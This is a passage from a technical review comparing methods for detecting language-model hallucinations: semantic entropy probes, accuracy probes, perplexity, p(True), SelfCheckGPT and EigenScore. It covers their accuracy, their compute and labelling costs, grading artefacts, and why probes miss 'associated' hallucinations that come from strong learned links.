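Probes on the hidden state at the end of the answer separated high from low semantic entropy with an AUC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Probes at the end of the question did only slightly worse. Later layers worked best for answers of a few words, while the best layer for whole sentences was more often in the middle, probably because the last layers mainly determine the wording of the next token.

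Question format explains some of the highest scores. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the probe for Llama 2 7B did very well even at early layers. BioASQ is the only one of the four datasets with many yes-or-no questions. If a model answers only "yes" or "no", its entropy can't exceed 0.69, however unsure it is, while its entropy on an open question can reach 2.30. A probe can therefore score well on BioASQ just by recognising yes-or-no questions.

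To rule out shortcuts like this, Kossen and colleagues changed the model's uncertainty without changing the questions. They put a passage containing the answer before each TriviaQA question. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates, most of which were near 0.9 without the passage, also shifted clearly downwards, although its training data included no prompts with passages.

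This is good evidence, but the passage also made the prompts longer and changed their format. A control with an irrelevant passage would show whether the probe was responding to those changes. The 26% accuracy figure is also puzzling, because an appendix to the same paper puts Llama 2 7B's accuracy on short TriviaQA answers at 65%. A different prompt could account for the gap, but Kossen and colleagues don't explain it.

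### Comparison with accuracy probes

Kossen and colleagues then used the same SEPs to predict whether answers were wrong, and compared them with accuracy probes trained on equally many graded answers. On the dataset they were trained on, the two kinds did about equally well, which is a good result for SEPs because they were trained without any graded answers. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy probes were better at most layers and on most tasks. The paper's table compares the probes across five models at their best layers. SEPs had a higher AUC in three of its six rows, by 2.8, 2.1 and 1.3 points, and a lower one in the other three, by 0.5, 1.9 and 2.0. The six differences average 0.3 points in favor of SEPs, and the three deficits are no larger than their standard errors.

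SEPs had a clear advantage over accuracy probes on new datasets. Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other three. SEPs scored higher by 10.5 points on Mistral 7B, 9.9 on Phi-3 Mini, 7.7 on Llama 2 7B and 6.2 on Llama 3 70B. On Llama 2 70B, the gain was 7.9 points for one of the two answer lengths and 2.2 for the other. But SEPs did not match semantic entropy computed from ten samples, or p(True) with the samples in its prompt.

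The size of the gain may depend partly on how the accuracy probes were built. For short answers, Kossen and colleagues graded correctness by word overlap with the reference answer, which produces some wrong labels. They also joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers. For Llama 2 7B, this gave each probe 20,480 weights to fit on about 2,000 examples, enough to memorise many labelling errors. Noisy labels can't be the whole explanation, because the gain of 6.2 points on Llama 3 70B came from answers that GPT-4o graded.

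### Is uncertainty easier to read than correctness?

Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, so the hidden states should contain it, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model. In support, they point out that SEPs predicted entropy with a clearly higher AUC than accuracy probes predicted correctness. They also suggest that an accuracy probe may learn which topics in the probe's training set the model is good at, which helps little on other question sets. The yes-or-no questions in BioASQ show that an SEP can learn the same kind of shortcut.

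If the explanation is right, SEPs should also have trouble detecting errors that a model makes consistently. When a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its entropy is 0 and the SEP's training label is "low", the same as for a fact the model has learned well. An accuracy probe would receive the label "wrong" for that answer. Associated hallucinations, which come from a strong learned link with the subject of the question, are likely to include many such errors.

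*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested how well semantic entropy detects wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and its AUC was only 0.58. Probes on the hidden states reached 0.77 to 0.92. The entropy was computed from five samples at a low temperature, which makes a model repeat its most likely answer, so ten samples at a higher temperature might have done somewhat better. TruthfulQA's questions also invite confident errors, which are rarer on ordinary questions.

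Repeated errors do occur on ordinary questions, though. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found that a large share of Qwen3 4B's answers to TriviaQA questions had zero entropy, including many wrong ones. An accuracy probe gave these answers a range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. The probe had a higher AUC than sampled entropy for this model (0.89 against 0.84) but a lower one for Llama 3.2 3B (0.81 against 0.88). Entropy's failure to detect repeated errors therefore matters more for models that make them often. Accuracy probes also have trouble with repeated errors, as Orgad and colleagues found on trivia questions.

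An SEP may partly overcome a limitation of its training labels, which miss wrong answers when all ten samples agree. Its score depends only on the hidden state, so it can still be high in these cases if the question resembles others on which the model was unsure. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, observed a similar effect with a small network that predicts how widely the answers spread. On TriviaQA, for four of seven models, the network detected wrong answers with a higher AUC than the sampled spread it was trained to predict. They attribute this partly to questions on which every sample agrees, where the sampled measure is always zero.

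Other experiments suggest that hidden states contain some information about correctness apart from uncertainty. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) splits hidden states into component features and identifies some associated only with uncertainty, some only with incorrect answers, and some with both. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the entropy of the first answer token with a probe trained to predict whether any of six sampled answers was correct. First-token entropy distinguished uncertain from confident errors with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87 on three models, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for the probe. On the task it was trained for, the probe outperformed first-token entropy by 11 and 15 points on two of the models and equalled it on the third.

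*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) found that hidden states added little to the prediction of correctness once the predictor had features computed from the sampled meanings. So on ordinary questions, the signal in hidden states may mostly reflect the model's uncertainty, though it also includes some further information about correctness. A probe trained on correctness is more useful where a model often repeats its mistakes.

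### Later comparisons

SEPs have not always outperformed accuracy probes on new datasets. Vathul, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Shed-Hd*, trained both kinds of probe on Llama 3.2 1B and scored them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for wrong and right answers. On datasets not used in training, accuracy probes scored 0.54 on BioASQ, 0.66 on TriviaQA and 0.65 on Jeopardy questions, while SEPs scored 0.52, 0.62 and 0.59. Accuracy probes also scored higher on all three when trained and tested on the same dataset.

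This contradicts Kossen and colleagues, but the results aren't directly comparable. Unlike AUC, F1 depends on a threshold, and the threshold that separates high from low entropy isn't necessarily the best one for separating wrong answers from right ones. Vathul and colleagues also tested only one model, which is much smaller than any that Kossen and colleagues used. Vathul and colleagues' own detector, a small recurrent network that processes the entropy of each token's probabilities in sequence, beat both probes on all three unseen datasets, scoring 0.65 to 0.68 without using hidden states.

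The two studies by Phillips and colleagues cover more models but train and test their probes on the same dataset. In the next table, every probe reads the last token of the question. The figures are AUCs averaged over the models, and "both probes" is a logistic regression that combines the two scores.

| Study | Questions | SEP | Accuracy probe | Both probes | Sampled semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
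| Phillips and colleagues, four models | TriviaQA | 0.745 | 0.801 | 0.824 | 0.826 |
| | BioASQ | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.732 | 0.760 |
| | MedicalQA | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.662 | 0.702 |
| Phillips and colleagues, seven models | TriviaQA | 0.759 | 0.771 | – | 0.804 |
| | MMLU | 0.628 | 0.679 | – | 0.663 |

Accuracy probes did better than SEPs in four of the five rows and equally well on BioASQ. A builder who has graded answers from the right kind of question has little reason to prefer an SEP. The four-model study had only 150 test questions per dataset, so its smaller differences are weak evidence, but the seven-model study had 1,000 and its results also favor accuracy probes.

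On TriviaQA, the two probes combined almost matched ten real samples while needing only a single pass over the question. On the other two datasets, the combination was hardly better than the best single probe. The four-model study also combined the accuracy probe with sampled entropy, which raised the average AUC on TriviaQA from 0.826 to 0.839 but lowered it on BioASQ from 0.760 to 0.744 and on MedicalQA from 0.702 to 0.691. One likely reason is that Phillips and colleagues fitted the combination on the accuracy probe's own training questions, so it may have relied too much on that probe.

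### Variants

*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) applies SEPs to code generation. It joins the hidden states of the last three layers and replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, which reached AUCs of 0.62 to 0.89 on test data. *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) uses SEPs to find contextual hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents. An existing detector, ReDeEP, estimates how much each answer token draws on the documents and how much it draws on facts stored in the model. Wang's version computes both estimates from SEP scores. One compares the score at the current token with the scores at the document tokens it attends to most, and the other measures how much the score changes when the hidden state passes through a feed-forward block. Wang reports accuracy gains of 3% to 10% over ReDeEP. Semantic entropy describes a set of answers to one question, so it is less clear what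 an SEP score at a single document token measures.

In the seven-model study, Phillips and colleagues used an embedding model to turn each of 32 sampled answers into a vector that represents its meaning. They then trained a network to predict, from the hidden state at the end of the question, where these vectors would fall. Instead of a single score, the network outputs a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, and a wider spread indicates that the language model is more uncertain about its answer. The network detected wrong answers less well than an SEP, with an average AUC of 0.71 on TriviaQA compared with 0.76. Its AUC fell by only 0.04 to 0.05 when they trained it on one of the two datasets and tested it on the other.

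Unlike an SEP, the network can also score a particular answer by how probable its meaning is under the predicted distribution. This score distinguished the model's real answer from an answer to another question with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.99, but its AUC for separating right from wrong answers was only 0.52 to 0.62. The network had learned what kind of answer fits a question, but a plausible wrong answer usually has a meaning close to the right one's.

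## Accuracy and cost compared with sampling and self-evaluation

A semantic entropy probe avoids generating ten extra answers but is usually somewhat less accurate. Several other detectors need no training, so a probe is only worth building if it is more accurate than they are or uses less compute.

### Detectors that need no training

The cheapest detectors use the probabilities from which the model draws each token. Perplexity is

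perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ)

where T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability the model gave to token t. If the three tokens of an answer had probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the average of −log p is 0.34 and the perplexity is 1.41. A model that was certain of every token would have a perplexity of 1. Token entropy needs the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written, not just the one it chose.

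Averaging can hide a single error in a long answer. If a model gives 499 tokens a probability of 0.9 and one wrong date a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 1.116, compared with 1.111 if the date also had a probability of 0.9.

A second approach is to ask the model about its answer. With stated confidence, the model writes how sure it is, for example "90%", which works with any chatbot because it requires only text. Kadavath and colleagues introduced p(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being true, which requires access to token probabilities. The version that Farquhar and colleagues tested also shows the model several sampled answers, so it requires generating those as well.

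SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) has the model answer the same prompt several more times, and a second model estimates how likely each sample is to contradict each sentence of the original answer. If a sentence gives a chemist's birth year and the estimates for four samples are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, the sentence scores their average, 0.68. Unlike semantic entropy, which gives every short answer to a question the same score, SelfCheckGPT can score a rare answer as riskier than a common one.

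EigenScore also samples, but it compares the samples' hidden states instead of their words. It takes one hidden state from each of K samples and computes their covariance matrix, which describes how the hidden states vary together. The eigenvalues λ of this matrix measure how far the samples spread in separate directions, and the score is the average of their logarithms:

EigenScore = (1/K) Σₖ log λₖ

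Samples with similar meanings should have similar hidden states and therefore small eigenvalues. Eigenvalues of 4 and 1 give a score of 0.69, while 0.04 and 0.01 give −3.91.

| Method | Access needed | Graded answers | Extra text from the model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, token entropy | Token probabilities | No | None | No |
| Stated confidence | Text | No | One short reply | No |
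| p(True) | Token probabilities | No | One short reply | No |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text | No | Several answers | To find contradictions |
| Semantic entropy | Text | No | Several answers | To group answers |
| EigenScore | Hidden states | No | Several answers | No |
| Accuracy probe | Hidden states | Yes | None | No |

### The cost of checking 500 tokens

Suppose a model has written a 500-token answer, and the methods that compare whole answers sample ten more of the same length. Other methods judge each claim separately. Han and colleagues extracted 1,732 claims from 30 biographies of at most 512 tokens, about 58 per biography, so the next table assumes 60 claims, with 15 tokens for each. For semantic entropy, it also assumes one question per claim and three sampled answers per question, with 15 tokens for each question and each answer.

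| Method | What it scores | Extra calls | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, token entropy | Each token | 0 | 0 |
| Probe on the model that wrote the answer | Each token | 0 | 0 |
| Probe on an observer model | Each token | 1 | 0 |
| p(True) | Whole answer | 1 | 1 |
| Stated confidence | Whole answer | 1 | About 3 |
| EigenScore | Whole answer | 10 | 5,000 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Each sentence | 10 | 5,000 |
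| Probe on separate claims | Each claim | 61 | 900 |
| p(True) on separate claims | Each claim | 61 | 960 |
| Semantic entropy on separate claims | Each claim | 241 | 4,500 |

The table leaves out some smaller computations. SelfCheckGPT also compares each sentence with each sample, which takes 250 comparisons for a 25-sentence answer, though a small model can make them. The observer model must read all 500 tokens, and a probe on separate claims requires a model to read each claim. Reading tokens is faster than generating them because a model can read many at once.

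The probe adds negligible computation. With 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, scoring all 500 tokens takes about four million operations, while an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion to generate one token.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, measured 31.9 milliseconds per token for Llama 3.2 3B, or 32.9 when also computing perplexity. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 16 seconds, and perplexity adds half a second. Sampling ten more answers one after another would add about 160 seconds. Generating them in parallel shortens the wait but still occupies the hardware.

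The gap in compute time can be much larger on big models. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) estimates that SelfCheckGPT with ten samples takes about ten minutes of GPU time per prompt on a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper's linear probe took 0.11 seconds once the hidden states were available.

On shorter answers, *OpenHalDet* recorded an average of 224 extra tokens for five samples, 68 for its version of p(True) and 3 for stated confidence. Its p(True) prompt evidently lets the model write more than one word. Most sampling methods took more than 430 seconds per 100 questions, while perplexity and SAPLMA took under five. One sampling method also took about five seconds, probably because it reused stored samples, so the token counts are a better guide than the times.

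### The cost of building the probe

Training a probe requires labelled data, a cost that the other methods avoid. Han and colleagues paid about $6.60 to label 1,000 claims, two-thirds of it for web searches. They trained each probe on 1,508 to 4,469 claims, so the labels for one probe cost roughly $10 to $30. Obeso and colleagues labelled a much larger set of long replies, which would cost about $15,000 to reproduce.

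Fitting a simple probe is cheap. Roy and colleagues ran their whole experiment on seven models, including the tests, in 0.9 GPU-hours.

A probe saves money over sampling only if it checks enough answers to cover the cost of its labels. If generated text costs $1 per million tokens, ten 500-token samples cost half a cent. At that price, $30 of labels costs as much as sampling for 6,000 answers, and $15,000 of labels costs as much as sampling for three million. A probe can't save money compared with perplexity, so it has to be more accurate to justify its cost.

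Too few labels can remove that advantage. The cost measurements in *OpenHalDet* used at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, about 60 of them for training, and SAPLMA averaged an AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 for perplexity. In the full evaluation, which used the same datasets and model but more training data, SAPLMA scored 0.72 and perplexity 0.67. The small runs tested only about 20 examples per dataset, so their scores are rough, but a 14-point drop for SAPLMA is large.

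### A hundred times fewer operations

Han and colleagues compared their claim probes with sampling on Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and on Gemma 2 9B. The probes were more accurate than semantic entropy, p(True) and SelfCheckGPT, and about as accurate as two graph-based methods.

The graph-based methods sample several more answers, split every answer into claims and merge claims with the same meaning. One method rates a claim by combining the number of answers that contain it with the model's stated confidence. The other, closeness centrality, rates a claim by how closely it is connected to the rest of the network of answers and claims. With ten samples on the 405-billion-parameter model, closeness centrality needed about 100 times as many operations as the probe. Much of this computation comes from comparing samples with each other, and the number of comparisons can grow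 with the square of the number of samples.

Probing does save computation, but some of the baselines were weak. The version of SelfCheckGPT used here drew no new samples. It prompted the model to judge each claim in the context of its earlier text, which makes it closer to p(True). Han and colleagues computed semantic entropy on only a fifth of the test claims because of the computation it requires, and they did not test token probabilities, the alternative to a probe that needs the least computation.

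The probes' AUC rises slightly with model size, and extra training data may explain part of this rise. The probe for the largest Llama was trained on 4,469 claims, compared with 1,531 for the smallest.

### When output confidence does better

Roy and colleagues compared linear probes with output confidence, a comparison that Han and colleagues left out. They asked seven models 500 TriviaQA questions. Output confidence is the probability of the answer's tokens, adjusted for length, which is much the same signal as perplexity.

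| Model | Parameters | Correct answers | Probe AUC | Output confidence AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 13% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 10% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 21% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 33% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 29% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 44% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
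| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 64% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Output confidence did better on every model with at least 410 million parameters. The paper's abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, on Pythia-6.9B, but the scores in the paper's table give a gap of 0.101 for that model.

Roy and colleagues' result doesn't contradict that of Han and colleagues, who compared probes with sampling on individual claims from long text. Roy and colleagues compared probes with token probabilities on short trivia answers and did not test sampling. The results of Obeso and colleagues also suggest that token probability is a much better sign of error in short answers than in long text.

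The probes also had less information, because they read only the position just before the answer and the first four positions after it, while output confidence used the whole answer. Each probe had about 400 training examples, far fewer than Han and colleagues used. But Roy and colleagues reported results for the best layer and position for each model, which should have favoured the probes. A small neural network improved the AUC by only about one point.

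The labels add some uncertainty. Roy and colleagues marked an answer correct only if it matched a reference answer exactly, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, so "The answer is Paris" would count as wrong if the reference was "Paris". Both detectors were therefore partly predicting how a model would phrase its answer. Six of the seven models had no instruction tuning, and most were small.

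Phillips and colleagues found the opposite on TriviaQA with a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B. An accuracy probe had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the probability of the answer. On medical questions, the probability had the higher AUC, at 0.69 compared with 0.64 for the probe.

Roy and colleagues argue that a probe's real advantage is that it can flag a question before the model starts to answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, the AUC at that point was only 0.63. A system that can wait for the answer would do better to use output confidence than probes like these.

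### Word overlap and answer length

The grading method can change which detector looks best. Many researchers compare answers with a reference using ROUGE-L, which scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. They often mark an answer wrong if its score is below 0.3.

If the reference is "Hartford" and the model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", the shared sequence is one word long. That word is one-sixth of the answer and all of the reference, so the score is 0.29 and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "12 May 1987" and the model writes "12 May 1978", the score is 0.67 and the wrong answer counts as correct.

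*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this grading with human judgments of 200 answers, many chosen because ROUGE-L and GPT-4o mini disagreed on them. Human judges agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" labels and 74% of GPT-4o mini's. Both graders would probably do better on an ordinary sample.

The paper then scored several untrained detectors against both sets of labels. The table shows AUCs averaged over three question sets.

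| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, word overlap | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini | Mistral 7B, word overlap | Mistral 7B, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

EigenScore appeared to be the best detector on both models when answers were labelled by word overlap, but semantic entropy did better with the better labels. The largest drop in score was for perplexity on Mistral's answers to Google search questions, from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a 31% drop, though the paper reports it as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score. On Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy scored slightly higher with the better labels, so word overlap doesn't inflate every result.

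Answer length explains much of the inflation. A long answer shares a smaller proportion of its words with a short reference, so ROUGE-L tends to mark it wrong even when it is correct. EigenScore also correlates with length, at 0.83 and 0.89 on the two models. A detector that mostly measures length will therefore agree with labels that also depend on length.

When GPT-4o mini labeled the answers, length was also a useful signal because wrong answers tended to be longer. With five example answers in the prompt, the length of a single Mistral answer had an AUC of 0.693, about the same as EigenScore's 0.694. The average length of ten samples reached 0.713, close to semantic entropy at 0.732. On Llama, the length of one answer reached 0.671, compared with 0.784 for perplexity. The length measures that came closest to semantic entropy use ten samples, so they save little computation.

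*The Illusion of Progress* tested no trained probes, but probes can have the same problem. If the training labels come from word overlap, a probe can score well by learning to recognise long answers. Kossen and colleagues graded their short answers by word overlap. A test of any probe should therefore include answer length as a baseline.

### Comparisons on newer models

The broadest comparison is *OpenHalDet*, which ran 16 detectors on the same answers across 17 datasets, including trivia, summaries, maths, code and calls to software tools. GPT-4o mini supplied the labels. The first two columns of the table show AUCs averaged over Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

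| Detector | All 17 datasets | TriviaQA | Llama 3.3 70B, seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (trained probe) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| p(True) | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| EigenScore | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The probe had the highest average in every column, but p(True) came within two points of it on the 70-billion-parameter model, and SelfCheckGPT came within one point on TriviaQA. The probe's lead was largest on tool calls, where it averaged 0.89, compared with 0.77 for perplexity. On code, p(True) scored 0.68 and the probe scored 0.67.

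Stated confidence did poorly on the smaller models but reached 0.71 on the largest, close to perplexity's score. The largest model's result covers only seven of the datasets, so model size may not be the only reason for the improvement.

*OpenHalDet* trained the probe separately on each dataset and tested it on other questions from the same dataset, which favours the probe. Semantic entropy may have scored low partly because the tasks included programs and long chains of reasoning, which are much harder to group by meaning than trivia answers, and partly because the test used only five samples. *OpenHalDet* also reverses a detector's scores if doing so raises its AUC on the test set. This prevents any detector from scoring below 0.5 and makes weak detectors look better than they are.

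Hussain and Kantarcioglu report a much larger lead for probes. On 500 answers from HaluBench, a linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.60 for p(True), 0.56 for token probability and 0.54 for SelfCheckGPT. Across twelve models, the probe averaged 0.88 and SelfCheckGPT 0.56.

This gap is probably larger than the advantage a probe would have on a model's own answers. Every model had exactly 250 right and 250 wrong answers, so the answers seem to have come with the dataset. If so, token probability measures how likely a model is to write someone else's text. The wording also helped predict the labels, since a simple comparison of words with a reference answer reached 0.77 without a language model.

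Hussain and Kantarcioglu found an even stronger form of this problem elsewhere. Four of their six test sets put both the correct and the false answer in the prompt, and the word comparison reached 0.98 on one of them. High scores on such sets are weak evidence of how well a detector would work in practice.

Liu and colleagues tested only methods that need no training, on commonsense and maths problems. p(True) had AUCs of 0.39 to 0.51 for Llama 3.2 3B, no better than guessing, and 0.68 to 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B. The prompt also seems to matter. On the same set of school maths problems, p(True) for Llama 3.2 3B had an AUC of 0.51 in this test and 0.72 in *OpenHalDet*, where the model wrote a longer reply.

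Liu and colleagues' detector reads hidden states without labels. At each token, it calculates how far the last hidden state would have to move before a different token became the most probable. A short distance suggests the model was uncertain. The distance, averaged over the answer, had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.78, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for perplexity and 0.60 to 0.76 for SelfCheckGPT with three samples. Calculating it added about 2% to generation time. Liu and colleagues say the advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long.

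All these comparisons used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. Stated confidence and p(True) may improve the most with stronger models, because both depend on how well a model can evaluate its own answers.

The final table collects AUCs from this and earlier sections. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the questions and grading differ between rows. Probes outperform token probability most clearly on long text, while the best method for short answers varies from test to test. The sampling column gives scores for semantic entropy, except for *OpenHalDet* and for Hussain and Kantarcioglu, where the scores are for SelfCheckGPT.

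| Study and test | Probe | Token probability or entropy | p(True) | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues, long text, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.87 | 0.71 | – | 0.71 |
| Obeso and colleagues, TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.94 | – | 0.91 |
| Orgad and colleagues, TriviaQA, Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.85 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Orgad and colleagues, TriviaQA, Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.85 | – | – |
| Farquhar and colleagues, one-sentence answers, six models | 0.69 | – | 0.70 | 0.79 |
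| Phillips and colleagues, TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.81 | 0.66 | – | 0.88 |
| Roy and colleagues, TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67 | 0.75 | – | – |
| *OpenHalDet*, 17 datasets, four models | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu, HaluBench, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

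## Which errors the internal signal misses

Models make many of their errors on subjects they have learned little about, so a probe could score well by detecting only whether the model has recalled something it learned. Such a probe would miss wrong answers that the model did recall. For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu", because his name appears so often near "Chicago" in training text. A probe that detects falsehood should flag this answer, but one that detects only missing knowledge would probably miss it.

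### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the part of a hidden state that shows whether a model has learned about a person or thing. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each hidden state h as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands:

h ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, aⱼ is how active the feature is, and b is a constant vector. For any one token, most of the aⱼ are zero.

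"Do I Know This Entity?" tested Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The paper then looked for features that, across all four types, were active on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on the real names "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

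These features affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues added a large multiple of the "unknown" direction to the hidden states, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals, and the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. The "unknown" direction also reduced later layers' attention to the name, which is necessary for retrieving facts about it. The effects on refusal were weaker in two larger models.

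Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in the model Claude. A circuit that is on by default makes Claude decline to answer, and features for known entities suppress that circuit. Claude therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude answered that Batkin plays chess. The same failure can occur naturally when Claude recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person.

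These features respond to the name rather than to the fact being asked about. Obama is familiar whether a user asks about his birthplace or his job, so a probe that relied on these features would rate both answers as safe. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that separates right from wrong answers just before the model replies. The best one in an earlier model, Gemma 2B, had an AUC of 0.73. It was also active on news reports about a fire whose cause was still under investigation, so it seems to detect missing information more than falsehood.

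### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested directly whether probes miss errors that a model recalls. They had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. The Obama example is theirs too, but only as an illustration, since they did not test birthplaces. (In their version of the true sentence, Obama studied in Chicago, which is also wrong.)

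Their method builds on earlier findings about how models recall facts. Early layers collect information about the subject at the subject's own tokens. Attention in the middle layers carries it to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers extract the requested fact. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages two KL divergences:

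JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and M is their average. In an invented example, the model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.6 normally and 0.1 when it can't attend to "Barack Obama". Treating all other tokens as one, the divergence is 0.15. The model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston, and it gives "Portland" as her birthplace a probability of 0.05 before blocking and 0.04 after. The divergence is only 0.0003 because her name hardly affected the answer.

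A wrong answer counted as an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated hallucination otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated. For Mistral 7B, the share was 14%.

They then trained separate detectors for the two kinds of error, each on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers. The table gives AUCs for Llama. The last row comes from a smaller test with 200 answers of each kind.

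| Detector | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's last token | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every detector did well on unassociated hallucinations and poorly on associated ones. At a threshold of 0.5, detection caught 87% of unassociated hallucinations while flagging 8% of correct answers. For associated ones, it caught 60% and flagged 32% of correct answers. Sampling doesn't solve the problem, because a strong association tends to produce the same answer each time, and semantic entropy misses repeated errors. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls such errors "stubborn".

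The probes struggled with associated hallucinations because, at layer 25 of 32, the hidden states for these errors were spread among those for correct answers. Unassociated hallucinations formed a separate cluster, probably because little information about the subject had reached the last token and the hidden states mostly reflected the wording shared by all the prompts.

Popular subjects are the harder case. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by how often people viewed their Wikipedia pages.

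| Subjects | Correct | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Llama made fewer errors about popular subjects than about obscure ones, but a larger share of those errors were associated, meaning they looked like correct recall. The share rose from about 1% for the least popular subjects to 29% for the most popular. If users ask mostly about well-known subjects, a probe's score on obscure ones will overstate how many errors it catches for those users.

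Cheang and colleagues also trained the models to refuse instead of giving a wrong answer. After training on unassociated hallucinations, Llama refused 82% of new prompts that had led to this kind of error, but only 28% of prompts that had led to associated hallucinations. It also refused 30% of the prompts it had previously completed correctly. Even after training on associated hallucinations, it refused only 33% of the prompts that had led to that kind.

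### How much the split explains

Associated hallucinations are hard to detect because they are defined as those that depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does. A detector that measured only this dependence would rate them as less likely to be hallucinations than many correct answers. This could explain why the probability of the answer had an AUC slightly below 0.5.

The test is still informative, because if hidden states also contained a strong signal for truth, a probe could use it even after the split had removed most of the difference in recall. Cheang and colleagues also corrupted the hidden states of the subject and the last token, which were not used to make the split. The effects on associated hallucinations and correct answers were again similar. But an answer that depends on attention to the subject must also depend on the subject's hidden state, so this check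 is only partly independent. The 16% share is less secure, because a lower threshold would have counted more errors as associated.

Other choices by Cheang and colleagues may have made their probes look weaker than they could be. The probes seem to have read only the prompt, and the one on the last token used only the final layer. Orgad and colleagues got their best results at the exact answer token, and the best layer is often earlier than the final one. Cheang and colleagues also tested two small models from 2024 on single facts about people, so the results may not apply to larger models or long-form text.

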